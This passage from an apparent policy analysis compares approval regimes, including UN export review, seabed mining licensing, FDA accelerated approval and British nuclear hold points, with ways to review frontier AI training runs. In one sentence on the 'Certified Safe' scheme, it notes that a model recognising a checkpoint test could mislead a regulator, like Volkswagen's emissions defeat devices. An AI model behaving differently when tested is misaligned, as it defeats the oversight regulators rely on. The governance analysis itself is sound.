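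The American share of the holds partly reflects how much work the United States put in. About 60 US officials, from the State, Defense and Energy departments and other agencies, checked each sale, and GAO calls their review the most thorough by any member. A country with fewer experts had the same power to object but would have found less to object to. The international review became nearly the same as the American one. The United States refused four of the 503 applications for a US export licence that met the UN's requirements in 2000 and 2001.

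An AI body whose members could each object would probably develop in the same way. The United States, Britain and China have far more people who can examine a training plan than most governments, so they would raise most of the objections. Some objections might be sound and some might have more to do with whose company was training the model, but the other members would lack the staff to tell which were which.

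#### A shorter list in 2002

In November 2001 the Security Council approved a list of goods that would need the committee's approval from 30 May 2002, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Iraq 'Oil-for-Food' Programme for Six Months* (2001). Resolution 1409 put a revised system in place in May 2002. Under the old rules, exporters needed specific permission for every sale to Iraq. The new rules allowed every sale except weapons and listed items with possible military uses. Only those items went to the committee, which would examine them separately so that UN staff could approve the rest of the contract.

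Before the reform, unlisted goods went to the committee by default. Afterward they passed by default, though members could still hold listed items. The MIRI draft's whitelist of permitted training techniques resembles the older system, since a new technique is prohibited until the technical body adds it. This is safer in a field where the next danger may come from something nobody has listed, but it also delays routine improvements.

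The members still had to agree on the list. They took two parts from existing controls, one on weapons of mass destruction and missiles and one on conventional military goods. The United States and Russia negotiated a third part, which covered nine categories, including telecommunications, sensors and computers. This part was the contentious one, but the members could argue about it once instead of over thousands of contracts.

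The committee's own report to the UN Security Council (2003) said that the change eased the supply of humanitarian goods and strengthened control over items with military uses. The officials and diplomats who spoke to GAO before the new rules began had expected the same. The new system had run for only about ten months when the US-led invasion began in March 2003.

Neither version covered sales that never reached the committee. GAO estimated that Iraq earned $6.6 billion from oil smuggling and illegal surcharges between 1997 and 2001, in addition to the $51 billion that the UN controlled. Iraq could spend the $6.6 billion on goods that no committee member had reviewed. Companies that hide an AI training run, or split it into smaller runs below the threshold, would likewise escape review under any voting rule.

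### Mining the deep seabed

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor outside national waters. A company needs a state to sponsor it and the Authority's approval for its plan of work. An agreement that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1994 sets out the approval process. The Legal and Technical Commission, which has 41 expert members, reviews the plan and then advises the Authority's Council of 36 states. The Council's voting threshold depends on that advice.

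| The Commission's advice | If the Council takes no decision | Votes needed to stop the plan, if all 36 members vote |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The plan passes, normally after 60 days | 24, including a majority in every chamber |
| Reject, or no advice | The plan does not pass | 13, or a majority in any one chamber |

The chambers are groups of states with a common interest. Three have only four members each, representing large consumers of the minerals, large investors in seabed mining and large exporters. The developing countries among the other 24 members form the fourth chamber.

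These small chambers make a recommended plan very hard to stop. If two of the four investor states support the plan, their chamber has no majority against it, and the plan passes even if the other 34 members of the Council oppose it. Since the Commission decides by a simple majority, the votes of 21 experts and two governments could be enough to approve a mine.

If the Commission does not support the plan, however, three members of one small chamber of the Council could block it against the wishes of the other 33. This gives the Commission's experts more power, as negative consensus did for the people who wrote trade rulings. If the Council does nothing, a recommended plan passes, but if the Commission makes no recommendation, the plan needs a positive vote.

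This default has applied to exploration plans, which follow the same procedure, but not yet to a commercial mine, because no company had sought the Authority's approval for one by July 2026.

#### The two-year rule

The 1994 agreement has another default, meant to keep the Council from blocking mining by never writing the rules for it. If a company intends to apply, its state can ask for the rules, and the Council must then finish them within two years. If the Council misses that deadline and an application is pending, it "shall none the less consider and provisionally approve" the applicant's plan.

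Nauru, a Pacific island state, made that request in June 2021. It sponsors a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The two years ended on 9 July 2023 with no rules in place.

The Council had weakened the default a little over three months earlier. In a March 2023 decision, it accepted that it must consider such a plan, but said that it "has the capacity to decide whether or not to provisionally approve it" (International Seabed Authority, 2023). It also stressed that the Commission need not recommend anything. This reading is strained, because the treaty's "shall" seems to apply to both "consider" and "provisionally approve". A company could have contested the reading through the treaty's dispute procedures, but only if it had applied and the Council had turned it down.

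In July 2023 the Council of the International Seabed Authority noted that it had received no plan since the deadline, and it aimed to adopt the rules in 2025 (International Seabed Authority, 2023). In a separate decision that year, it said that if an application arrived before the rules were adopted, it would return to the meaning of the two-year rule before the Commission finished its review (International Seabed Authority, 2023). Nauru's contractor said it would prefer to wait for the rules but reserved its right to apply without them (RNZ, 2023).

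The deep-sea mining rules were still unfinished in July 2026. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) counts 46 countries that want a moratorium or a precautionary pause on mining. Contractors have spent less on exploration than planned, and they blame the missing rules. The Council will resume talks in March 2027, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026).

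The default, which was meant to force a decision, therefore had little effect beyond putting the subject on the agenda and causing the Council to hold more meetings. The body it was supposed to constrain also got to interpret it. An AI treaty that says "approved if the standards are late" would need someone other than the reviewer to interpret those words.

#### A permit from the United States

In 2025, without waiting for the Authority, The Metals Company's American subsidiary asked the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) for permission to explore and mine many of the areas that the group was exploring under contracts with the Authority. The United States has never joined the Law of the Sea Convention, the treaty that created the Authority, and has had its own seabed mining law since 1980. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, said that any unilateral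 mining would violate international law.

The Authority opened an inquiry into whether the company's other subsidiaries were still complying with their contracts. In June 2026 two of them took the Authority to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, saying the inquiry was unfair. On 18 July the tribunal allowed the inquiry to continue but told the Authority to respect the companies' right to due process. That month the Council extended the exploration contract of one of the two companies, Nauru Ocean Resources, for five years.

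The Council extended the contract while the contractor's sister company was preparing to go ahead without the Council. The 1994 agreement says that the Council shall grant an extension if the contractor has tried in good faith to keep to its plan and had good reasons for not finishing, and the Commission had recommended one. Greenpeace called the extension a "dangerous precedent", but several governments insisted that it settled nothing about the inquiry.

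NOAA has since certified the company's exploration application. Two conservation groups sued over the certification on 30 September, arguing that the agency had not let the public see the relevant documents (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). On 9 November the company said it expected NOAA's decision by mid-December (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)).

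The case matters more for an AI treaty than the details of the Council's votes do. If a powerful state stays outside the treaty, a company may be able to get its permit there, and it has more reason to do so if the treaty's reviewer is stricter or slower. The United States had not signed even the September 2026 call for governments to explore an international AI institution. Belfield's plan to deny advanced chips to states without a certified regime addresses this problem, but it would work poorly against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

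### What would an AI reviewer have to do without?

The ECB can decide in two weeks because the law specifies what a bank must have. An AI reviewer that had to decide whether a run's risk was "acceptable" would be more like the seabed Council, which has had a procedure for voting on mines since 1994 but still has no rules for judging them. The reviewer could start with questions that have clear answers, such as whether the national regulator received every required document and whether independent experts tested the data centre's security. A short review period and deemed approval are much easier to defend for these checks than for a judgement about what a new model might do.

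Technical standards also helped where they existed. The Commission could compare the predicted radiation from the French tests with dose limits that the member states had agreed in 1980, but the residents of Tahiti argued that the Commission had ignored landslides and tidal waves, which radiation limits do not cover. The UN committee could borrow much of its list from existing export controls. The Seabed Authority is still working on limits for harm to the marine environment, and Brazil has complained that there is too little scientific evidence to support some of them. For AI, compute is easy to count, but governments have not agreed on a limit for dangerous capability or on how to measure it.

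Courts may be the hardest to replace. The EU and the seabed treaty each already had a court, and both courts ruled on urgent requests within weeks, fast enough to matter for a 90-day training run. An AI treaty could create a court or use an existing one, but it would also have to specify who can bring a case. A developer that the body refuses would pass the test that the three residents of Tahiti failed, because the refusal would be addressed to it or plainly single it out. People whom a dangerous model might harm would fail the test, because the model would threaten everyone else in the same way. The court would therefore hear complaints that the reviewer had been too strict, but rarely that it had been too lenient. Letting any member state challenge a permit without showing special harm would partly correct this imbalance, though rivals could use the same right to delay each other's runs.

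The EU bodies also work among states that depend on one another for trade, money and much else, so a government that defies one decision puts its other dealings with them at risk, though France tested its weapons anyway. An AI reviewer could count on far less goodwill between the United States and China.

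## What does conditional approval change?

A council that cannot agree on whether to permit or refuse a training run may still agree to approve it with conditions. These conditions can apply at different times.

Before the hypothetical company starts its 3.1×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run, the permit might require that outside experts try and fail to steal a dummy copy of the model's parameters. Throughout the run, it might limit use of the half-trained model to 200 named employees and cap the training compute. At a hold point, the company would stop training, test a checkpoint and wait for a further decision.

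Each of these terms can lead to a dispute.

| Term | Evidence that the company has met it | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Security test before the start | The outside experts' report | Did the experts try hard enough? |
| Limit on internal use | Access logs, which the company keeps | Are the logs complete? |
| Compute ceiling | Number of chips, their speed and their running time | Does further training after the main run count? |
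| Checkpoint test at a hold point | Test scores | Did the testers bring out everything the model can do? |

Conditions postpone the questions of proof and default but don't remove them. Somebody still has to show that the company has met each condition, and a rule has to determine whether the run continues during a dispute. A dispute about the security test arises before the run starts, so the run will normally wait. If the dispute is about the access logs, the run is already under way and will normally continue unless someone stops it. At a hold point, the drafters can make either waiting or continuing the default.

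### An ambiguous test and a late reviewer

Suppose the hold point is at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and the permit lets training continue only if the model completes fewer than 20% of a set of hacking tasks. The company reaches the hold point at the end of day 29 and pauses. Its own testers get a score of 16%. Outside testers, who give the model better tools, get 23%. The reviewer has until the end of day 40 to decide which result counts, but does not answer until the end of day 60.

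| | Automatic suspension | Automatic continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Days 41 to 60 | The chips are idle or doing other work | Training continues |
| Compute used by the end of day 60 | 1.0×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 1.7×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| Cost of idle chips because of the late answer, at $2 per chip-hour | Up to $96 million | None |
| If the answer is yes | Training ends on day 121 | Training ends on day 101 |
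| If the answer is no | The model is still the one that the testers examined | The model has had about 70% more training than the one they examined |
| If no answer ever comes | The run never finishes | Training ends on day 101 |

If a missed date automatically suspends the run, a reviewer can stop it permanently without ever refusing it. If the run automatically continues, the company gains by prolonging the argument, for instance by sending long criticisms of the outside test. As a compromise, a missed date could allow only another 2×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about six days of training. The permit would then need a default for what happens after those six days.

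The default matters only if the reviewer is late. If the reviewer answers on day 40 that it cannot tell which score is right, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The company must stop training if it had to show a score below 20%, but training resumes if the reviewer had to show a score of 20% or more.

### The "Certified Safe" scheme

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe*, the 2024 proposal for US approval before and after training, is an early attempt to work out such terms in detail. It would cover any model a company plans to train with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A board of officials and independent experts would examine the company's application for a training authorisation. By the start of training, the company would need to have safety measures in place that were strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than it expected.

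The most original part of the application is a set of forecasts. The company would predict the model's scores at several checkpoints, with an uncertainty range for each. It would have a reason to forecast honestly, because predicting scores that were too high would mean paying for security it did not need, and predicting scores that were too low would risk a pause.

A score outside the predicted range would not automatically stop training. The company would revise its later forecasts and might have to strengthen its security. The board could force a pause in extreme cases, for example if the model already matched the best existing models a third of the way through training and still had much room to improve. The scheme requires approval before training and again before deployment, but in between it works like objection-only review, since the run continues unless the board acts. Salvador accepts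 that a company may be unable to explain a surprising result. The board might then have to settle for better forecasts at later checkpoints.

During training, the regulator and the company would write a list of deployment requirements, called the "certification basis". The regulator could add special conditions for unusual designs, as aviation regulators do for aircraft. The Airbus A380 had 32. Writing the list during the run saves time and lets the regulator respond to what the model turns out to do. But the company would spend much of its training budget before it knew exactly what deployment required, so it would have a strong reason to argue for requirements its model could meet. Salvador also proposes standard requirements for all models, which would leave less to argue about.

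Salvador calls five obstacles "deep", meaning that the scheme needs much more work on them if it is to succeed. A company might secretly use its model internally. Regulators might fail to list every danger, and companies might be unable to prove that they had met each requirement. Better algorithms could make the compute threshold less useful, and the process could slow American developers down. Salvador also warns of cheating, citing Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million diesel vehicles with devices that cut emissions in laboratory tests but not in normal driving. A model that recognises a checkpoint test could mislead a regulator in much the same way, even if its developer is honest.

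#### Later work

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) criticises the assumption, behind most rules for frontier AI, that capabilities grow mainly because developers use more compute and data in pretraining, the long first stage of training. If capabilities increasingly come from other sources, a hold point at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP could come well after the capability it was meant to catch has emerged. *Certified Safe* partly avoids this problem by counting the later stages of training towards its threshold and allowing the regulator to include an unusual model that falls below it. The checkpoint forecasts could also expose a sudden jump in ability during the run, whatever its cause.

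Drawing on Salvador's scheme, Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that similar approval rules would probably survive in US courts, but that ordinary administrative procedure is too slow for AI. For example, an agency that wants to put the same questions to ten or more companies or people needs clearance from the White House budget office. Mark and Scher say this can take up to 208 days, though the steps they list add up to 268. On either figure, a developer could complete the hypothetical run twice before the agency could send its questions. The agency would need new clearance whenever it updated its safety requirements, so Mark and Scher want Congress to grant exemptions. The clearance rules would apply to a US regulator collecting evidence for an international body, though not to the body itself.

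They also advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to, and from when. This affects how drafters should word a hold point. If the permit covers training only up to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the developer has no right to the rest of the run and must apply for it. If the permit covers the whole run but the regulator may suspend it, a suspension takes away a right the developer already had, and a court would be more likely to demand reasons and a hearing.

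AI companies have written comparable conditions for themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, describes three developers' policies that provide for tests during training and for halting development if safeguards are insufficient. Under these policies, however, the developer itself decides whether it has met the conditions.

### Drugs approved before the proof is complete

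The FDA has been granting conditional approvals since 1992. Under its accelerated approval programme, a company can sell a drug for a serious disease on indirect evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, if that evidence is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit to patients. The FDA can require the company to confirm the benefit in a further trial. The drug stays on sale in the meantime, even if the trial is late, unless the FDA or the company withdraws it.

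Many of these trials have been late. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, counted 278 accelerated approvals through 2021. Of these, 104 had incomplete trials, and 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four had trials that were between five and nearly twelve years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the 18 drugs with overdue trials.

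The rate is higher if the count includes trials that companies finished late. Of 177 follow-up trials of treatments approved between 2012 and July 2021, 54% missed their due date, according to RAPS's *Study*, a news report from a society for regulatory professionals. Among trials for conditions other than cancer, 93% did. National Public Radio also found that 42% of outstanding studies had taken more than a year to begin or had not begun, according to MPR News' *FDA has new leverage over companies looking for a quicker drug approval* (2023).

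Companies are not always to blame for delays, and BioPharma Dive lists changes in standard treatment and in drug ownership among the main causes. A late trial does not mean that a drug is useless. Among the 139 approvals with completed trials, the trials finished an average of 48 months after approval, according to Medical Economics. If the FDA had insisted on finished trials, patients would have waited about four years longer for the drugs that worked.

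A conditional approval can also take the place of a refusal. In HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, the inspector general examined 24 drugs and found that the FDA had approved three despite the concerns of its own reviewers or outside advisers. BioSpace's *Inspector General Questions FDA’s Accelerated Approval for Biogen, Sarepta Drugs* reports what happened to them:

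- **Makena**, for preventing premature birth, won approval in 2011. The FDA withdrew it in April 2023, citing evidence that it did not improve newborns' health.
- **Aduhelm**, for Alzheimer's disease, won approval in 2021. Its maker withdrew it in January 2024 after a disappointing launch and congressional inquiries.
- **Eteplirsen**, for a muscle-wasting disease, won approval in 2016. Eight years later, its confirmatory trial had not yet shown that it worked.

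Three drugs out of 24 are too few to show how often the FDA overrules its doubters this way. But the doubters waited a long time for an answer, with Makena on sale for about twelve years.

#### The 2022 reform

FDLI's *The Accelerated Approval Program* explains that companies already had to commit to dates for their trials before they received accelerated approval. But the FDA had no way to insist that a trial had started. In RAPS's *FDA and industry support fixes to accelerated approval*, the senior FDA official Jacqueline Corrigan-Curay recalled that if a drug met all the other criteria but the study was not done, "we couldn't say no".

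Congress changed this in a law enacted on 29 December 2022, summarised in Cooley's *FDORA Changes to the FDA Accelerated Approval Program* (2023). The FDA must now specify the conditions of any required trial by the time it approves the drug, and it may require the trial to be under way before approval (Covington's *Return of the UFA Riders*). The law also created a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. Citeline's *Accelerated Approval Reforms Give US FDA More Power And Flexibility* pointed out that the FDA would still have considerable discretion over when to require an early start, and that Congress had not granted some of the powers the agency wanted.

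The reform lets the FDA make its demand while the company still needs its approval, when the agency has the most leverage. A drug with a late trial still stays on sale by default until somebody withdraws it. It is too early to judge how well the reform works. In January 2025 the inspector general still described the confirmatory trial as a safeguard "limited in execution", according to Pharmacy Times (2025), but the three drugs that caused concern all predate the new law.

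An AI treaty could apply the same lesson by requiring the outside testers to have their contracts, equipment and access before training starts. If a company only promises to arrange these before the hold point, it may reach that point without any test results.

### Hold points in British nuclear licensing

British nuclear regulation uses the opposite default. The company building a plant divides the work into stages. Where the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) specifies, the company may not move from one stage to the next "without the consent of ONR", according to ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017). If ONR orders a halt, work cannot resume without its consent, much like a pause order in the draft AI treaties. The licence also contains conditions that apply throughout, such as operating limits based on the plant's safety case. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and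 Nuclear Site Licensing* says that ONR still attaches the same 36 standard conditions to every site licence.

A site licence does not allow a company to start nuclear construction. In 2022 ONR turned down the licence application for Sizewell C, a planned power station in Suffolk, because of problems with the shareholders' agreement and the ownership of the land. It granted the licence once the company had resolved them, as The Construction Index's *Sizewell C secures nuclear site licence* reports.

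ONR sometimes sets hold points long before there is any radioactive material on site. ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023) says that this prevents the "foreclosure of options" and reduces the scope for "reverse" risk arguments, presumably a company's claims that a fault is too expensive to fix once the plant is built.

#### The reactor vessel at Hinkley Point C

In 2024 ONR had to decide whether the company could install the pressure vessel for the first of two reactors at Hinkley Point C, in Somerset. The vessel is a steel container of nearly 500 tonnes that will hold the fuel. Installing it posed little direct nuclear risk, and ONR would probably not have required formal consent because of that risk alone. But ONR had questions about how the vessel was made, including irregularities in a Japanese steelmaker's records, and it wanted to publish the reasons for its decision.

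ONR's *LC 19(4) Consent* (2025) shows that a company can pass a hold point with work left to do. Six of the 20 points open when the vessel left the factory were still open. ONR had also agreed to postpone 15 of the 64 findings from its earlier design review that were due to be closed by this stage. The company had 12 other actions to finish in the four weeks before the lift, and ONR planned to issue its consent only about a week before the lift.

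This resembles the slippage in drug trials, but the consequences are milder. Patients take an unconfirmed drug while its trial is late, whereas the reactor cannot run until the remaining checks are finished. ONR's inspectors judged that the six open points did not affect the installation, and expected the company to close them before a later round of tests. ONR had also said at the start of construction that it would keep hold points in place until the plant began operating (ONR (2017)). A half-trained AI model falls between the drug and the reactor, because the public cannot use it yet, but thieves could copy it and the developer's staff could use it.

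ONR approved installation of the second reactor's vessel much faster. It relied on its experience with the first and needed only one readiness inspection, according to its *Regulator streamline approvals process for Hinkley Point C Unit 2 reactor installation* (2026). A reviewer of AI runs could save time in the same way when a developer repeats an earlier run with small changes. The reviewer might save less time on a frontier run, because the two reactors share a design, while a new frontier model is supposed to do things its predecessor could not.

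ONR released both vessels. In 2022 it also let the company begin large-scale mechanical and electrical work, after what ONR's *Permission granted for next construction phase at Hinkley Point C* (2022) calls an in-depth assessment. These are the regulator's own accounts of its approvals, so they reveal little about how it behaves when a company is not ready. They do show that a regulator can maintain a strict default over many years of construction.

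Speed is a bigger obstacle for AI. ONR typically advises companies to allow three months for a permission, about as long as the whole hypothetical training run. A reviewer of AI training runs would have to do most of its work before the hold point, by agreeing on the tests, the pass marks and the testers.

When a decision is contentious, the ONR official in charge also sends the proposed decision to at least two colleagues, who normally have five working days to reply in writing and may not discuss it with each other before replying. The decision needs the support of every colleague consulted, and a panel may try to resolve any disagreement. This works inside an agency whose staff share a purpose, but governments on an international council would probably confer even if the rules forbade it.

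### Money already spent

By the hold point at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the hypothetical company would have used about $139 million of chip time at $2 an hour. A hold point at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would come on day 3, after about $14 million of chip time. The reviewer would then face less pressure to let the run continue, but would learn less from the tests because the model would have had only about 3% of its planned training. Drafters could use both hold points and use the early one mainly to check security and monitoring.

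AI developers can pause more easily than builders because they can save a checkpoint and resume from it months later. A pause therefore wastes little of the earlier work, but a final refusal would waste nearly all of it. That difference may tempt a reviewer to keep extending a pause instead of refusing.

### Does a compromise settle the disagreement?

In the first example, the council split seven to seven with one abstention, but ten members voted for the run once approval came with a security test and a hold point. The security test was a real compromise because it addressed the opponents' fear of theft and could change their minds before training began.

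A hold point may leave the council's disagreement unresolved, because supporters can vote for it expecting the model to pass and opponents can vote for it expecting the model to fail. If the result is ambiguous, the council may split seven to seven again. The supporters would then be one vote short of restarting the run if it had been suspended automatically. If the run had continued automatically, the opponents would be one vote short of stopping it, and by then the company would have a partly trained model.

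Even so, the delay can be worthwhile. Before training, the members can only argue about forecasts, but at the hold point they have a model to test, and a clear result might change several votes. The council should agree on the pass mark before the run starts, when nobody knows which side it will favour. It should also decide then what happens if the testers disagree, because if it waits for the scores, its members will side with the testers who support their existing view of the run.

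## Which mistakes does each design make, and when is each worth its cost?

A reviewer can err by letting a dangerous run proceed or by stopping or delaying a safe one. Here, "dangerous" means that the run would actually cause serious harm, not just that it exceeds a treaty's risk limit. If the deadline passes before anyone has read the file, the run starts under objection-only review even if it is dangerous, and waits under affirmative approval even if it is safe. Under conditional approval, the same choice between letting a run proceed and making it wait comes up again at each hold point.

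### A second yes

Every reviewer sometimes rejects good projects and accepts bad ones. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) examines how these mistakes combine under different organisational structures. In a hierarchy, every level must approve a project before it goes ahead. In a polyarchy, any one of several units can accept a project, even if others have rejected it.

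A national regulator followed by an international body is a hierarchy. Suppose each approves 90% of safe runs and 20% of dangerous ones, and they make their mistakes independently. These percentages are invented, since nobody has measured them for AI. If both must agree, only 20% × 20% = 4% of dangerous runs get through, compared with 20% under the national regulator alone. But the share of safe runs that go ahead also falls, from 90% to 90% × 90% = 81%.

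For the last two rows of the table, we assume that the international body misses its deadline on a third of the files it receives, as in the earlier queue example.

| Who must agree | Dangerous runs with permission at the deadline | Safe runs without permission at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| National regulator alone | 20% | 10% |
| Either reviewer | 36% | 1% |
| Both, and the body reads every file in time | 4% | 19% |
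| Both, but the body misses a third of deadlines and its silence is consent | 9% | 16% |
| Both, but the body misses a third of deadlines and its silence blocks the run | 3% | 46% |

In the last row, about two-thirds of the held-up safe runs are only waiting, and the body would eventually approve most of them.

The value of requiring a second approval depends on how many runs are dangerous. If one of the twenty frontier runs in a year is dangerous, a second reviewer who answers on time would stop about one more dangerous run every six years and 1.7 more safe runs every year. That is worthwhile if a dangerous run does more than about eleven times as much harm as refusing a safe one. If only one run in a thousand is dangerous, it must do about 560 times as much harm as refusing a safe one.

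In practice the two reviewers' mistakes would not be independent, because both would read the same developer's file. If the developer left out a worrying test, both would probably miss it. The international body would therefore add more protection by running its own tests than by rereading the national regulator's papers.

The international veto could also change how the national regulator works. In *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007) analysed an overseer whose only power is to veto an agency's new rules and who sees only some of the agency's effort. They found that such a veto can improve the agency's work, but that it also leads the agency to put too much effort into what the overseer can see and too little into the rest. A national AI regulator might likewise write longer reports and spend less time talking informally with engineers who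 doubt their employer's plan.

Adding reviewers can reduce both mistakes if they decide by majority vote. A panel of three independent reviewers, each as good as those in the example, would pass about 10% of dangerous runs and refuse about 3% of safe ones, both lower rates than a single reviewer's. But each file would need three reviews, so a body that can finish four reviews a month could decide only one or two cases a month. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) weigh the extra reviewing against the two kinds of mistake to find the best committee size and level of consensus.

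### Is a slow reviewer worth waiting for?

Suppose the reviewer needs more time. Waiting pays if

*p* × *q* × *H* > *D*

where *p* is the chance that the run is dangerous, *q* is the chance that the review would catch the danger and stop the run, *H* is the harm, and *D* is the cost of the delay.

If *p* is 0.1%, *q* is 50% and *H* is $1 trillion, waiting prevents an expected $500 million of harm. That justifies a delay costing $200 million, which is about what the hypothetical company would lose if its 100,000 chips stood idle for 42 days at $2 an hour each. If *q* is only 10%, the expected saving falls to $100 million, which is less than the delay costs. The delay is justified only if the reviewer has at least a 20% chance of catching the danger.

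A better reviewer justifies a longer wait. With *q* at 50%, the expected saving would cover the cost of 104 idle days. A six-month queue would cost nearly $880 million, more than the review is worth, although the company would presumably find other work for the chips.

The same arithmetic applies to extensions. Each extra week costs about $34 million, so it is justified only if it raises *q* by at least 3.4 percentage points. An extra week might do that if the reviewer expects an important test result during it, but probably not if the reviewer only wants to reread the file.

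Nobody knows *p* or *H* for a frontier run, and small changes in *p* can reverse the answer. If *p* is 1%, even a reviewer with a 10% chance of catching the danger would justify a delay costing $1 billion, but if *p* is 0.01%, a perfect reviewer would not justify one costing $200 million. Scher and colleagues mention experts who put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10%. People who accept that figure will tend to use a much higher *p* than people who find it absurd, though it is not an estimate for a single run. Much of the argument over defaults comes from this disagreement, which no voting rule will settle.

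#### What the test leaves out

The formula holds only if the review never stops a safe run. If a reviewer refuses one safe run in ten, and each would have been worth $5 billion to society, these refusals add an expected $500 million to the cost of reviewing. Waiting would then cost more than it saves, even with *q* at 50%.

It also treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 trillion as no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion. A government might reasonably pay much more than $1 billion to avoid that risk, just as people pay more for house insurance than they expect to claim. The case for waiting is even stronger if the harm is irreversible, as extinction would be, because a delayed run can still start later.

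Rivals outside the treaty weaken the case. If there is a 70% chance that an outside developer will soon cause the same harm anyway, the expected saving falls from $500 million to $150 million. Falling behind a rival may also be harmful in itself. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), a US research group, thinks that AI regulations are "more likely to disadvantage the United States disproportionately". It argues that China has a history of accepting the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding their burdens. On this view, *D* could be far larger than the cost of idle chips. MIRI replies that nobody benefits from building a superhuman machine that goes out of control. But this reply applies only to dangerous runs, and a government that delays a safe run may still fall behind.

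The formula also omits any chance to catch the danger after training begins. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that dangerous properties are likely to arise during training, when they are also hardest to assess. Before training, *q* may therefore be low however long the reviewer takes. A hold point gives the reviewer another chance with better evidence, so waiting at the start gains less. The exception is harm that could come before the hold point, such as the theft of a half-trained model.

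Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study a similar problem in general terms and work out when a regulator should promise not to review an activity a second time. In their model, more information about the activity's effects on others becomes available only once a company has started it, and undoing it then is costly. Separating two merged companies, for instance, is expensive once they have combined their staff and factories. Pausing a training run costs much less, because the company can save a checkpoint, so drafters have little reason to give up the second review.

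### How companies respond to the rule

The calculations so far treat the reviewer's files as fixed. But companies consider the rule when deciding which runs to file and how much evidence to gather.

#### Who files?

Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), built a mathematical model of a firm that knows more about its product than the regulator does. The firm can run up to two tests, and everyone sees the results. At each stage it can submit the product, test again if it has a test left, or give up. Testing and submitting both cost money. A firm with a more promising product needs one successful test to meet the regulator's standard, and a firm with a less promising one needs two. The regulator cannot tell which kind of firm it faces.

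Firms with the best private information and good early results tend to file first, while the others test again or withdraw. The regulator can deter firms from submitting the worst products by rejecting some applications, but it cannot reliably separate products just above its standard from those just below. It therefore rejects some products that meet the standard and approves some that don't. In the model, a regulator that knew what the firm knew and could run its own experiments would make neither mistake.

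Companies do a lot of this sorting before a regulator sees anything. Carpenter and Ting had reliable records for 16,723 drugs that had gone beyond laboratory and animal testing. Companies had submitted only 2,789 (17%) to the FDA and had abandoned the rest or left their status unresolved. A reviewer of AI runs would also see only the plans that companies chose to submit, so a high approval rate might mean that companies had dropped their weakest plans, not that the reviewer was lax.

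In the model, filing fees also have a drawback. If submitting is expensive, the regulator takes each submission as a sign that the firm is confident, so it approves more of them, including more bad products. A large fee might shorten the queue for a reviewer of AI training runs but make the reviewer too trusting of the files that remain.

#### How much evidence do they gather?

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that pays for research and profits from approval whether or not its product is good. Each result raises or lowers everyone's confidence in the product. The company stops researching when confidence is high enough to win approval or too low to justify paying for more.

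Suppose approving a safe run brings the reviewer a benefit of 1 and approving a dangerous one brings a loss of 9. The reviewer breaks even at 90% confidence that the run is safe, because 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9. If the company may apply only once and the reviewer has to answer yes or no, the company will stop testing as soon as confidence reaches 90%, because another test would cost money and might lower that confidence.

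A reviewer who can always ask for more evidence will demand more than 90%, since the company pays for the tests. But a company that has to meet a higher standard gives up sooner when early results are bad. Henry and Ottaviani compare these two arrangements with a third, in which the reviewer fixes the standard in advance.

| What the reviewer can do | Confidence needed for approval | Bad products approved | Good products abandoned |
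|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a single application yes or no | Lowest | Most | Fewest |
| Fix the standard before research starts | In between | In between | In between |
| Keep asking for more evidence | Highest | Fewest | Most |

The company and the reviewer both do better with a fixed standard than with open-ended questions. The reviewer can set the standard a little lower than it would otherwise like, which leads the company to keep testing for longer. *Article IV* of the book's draft treaty instead allows unlimited requests and extensions, so a developer might not bother to investigate a doubtful but useful project.

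Henry and Ottaviani find that when research or delay is expensive enough, a single yes-or-no answer is best for the company and the reviewer combined, even though it lets through the most bad products. This supports short reviews without repeated questions. But the reviewer in their model always gives an answer, so the finding doesn't support letting runs start without review.

The result is also less reassuring when the possible harm is enormous. If the reviewer loses 999 times as much by approving a dangerous run as it gains by approving a safe one, the break-even confidence rises to 99.9%. A company that sees little hope of reaching that level will do no research.

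The model also assumes that the company cannot hide its results. Henry and Ottaviani note that private research would lead to the same outcome if the company could prove its results and the reviewer knew how long the research had lasted. An AI treaty could come close to meeting those conditions by requiring developers to register each safety test before they run it. If a developer registered ten tests but submitted only nine results, the reviewer could ask about the missing one.

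#### How do they avoid filing?

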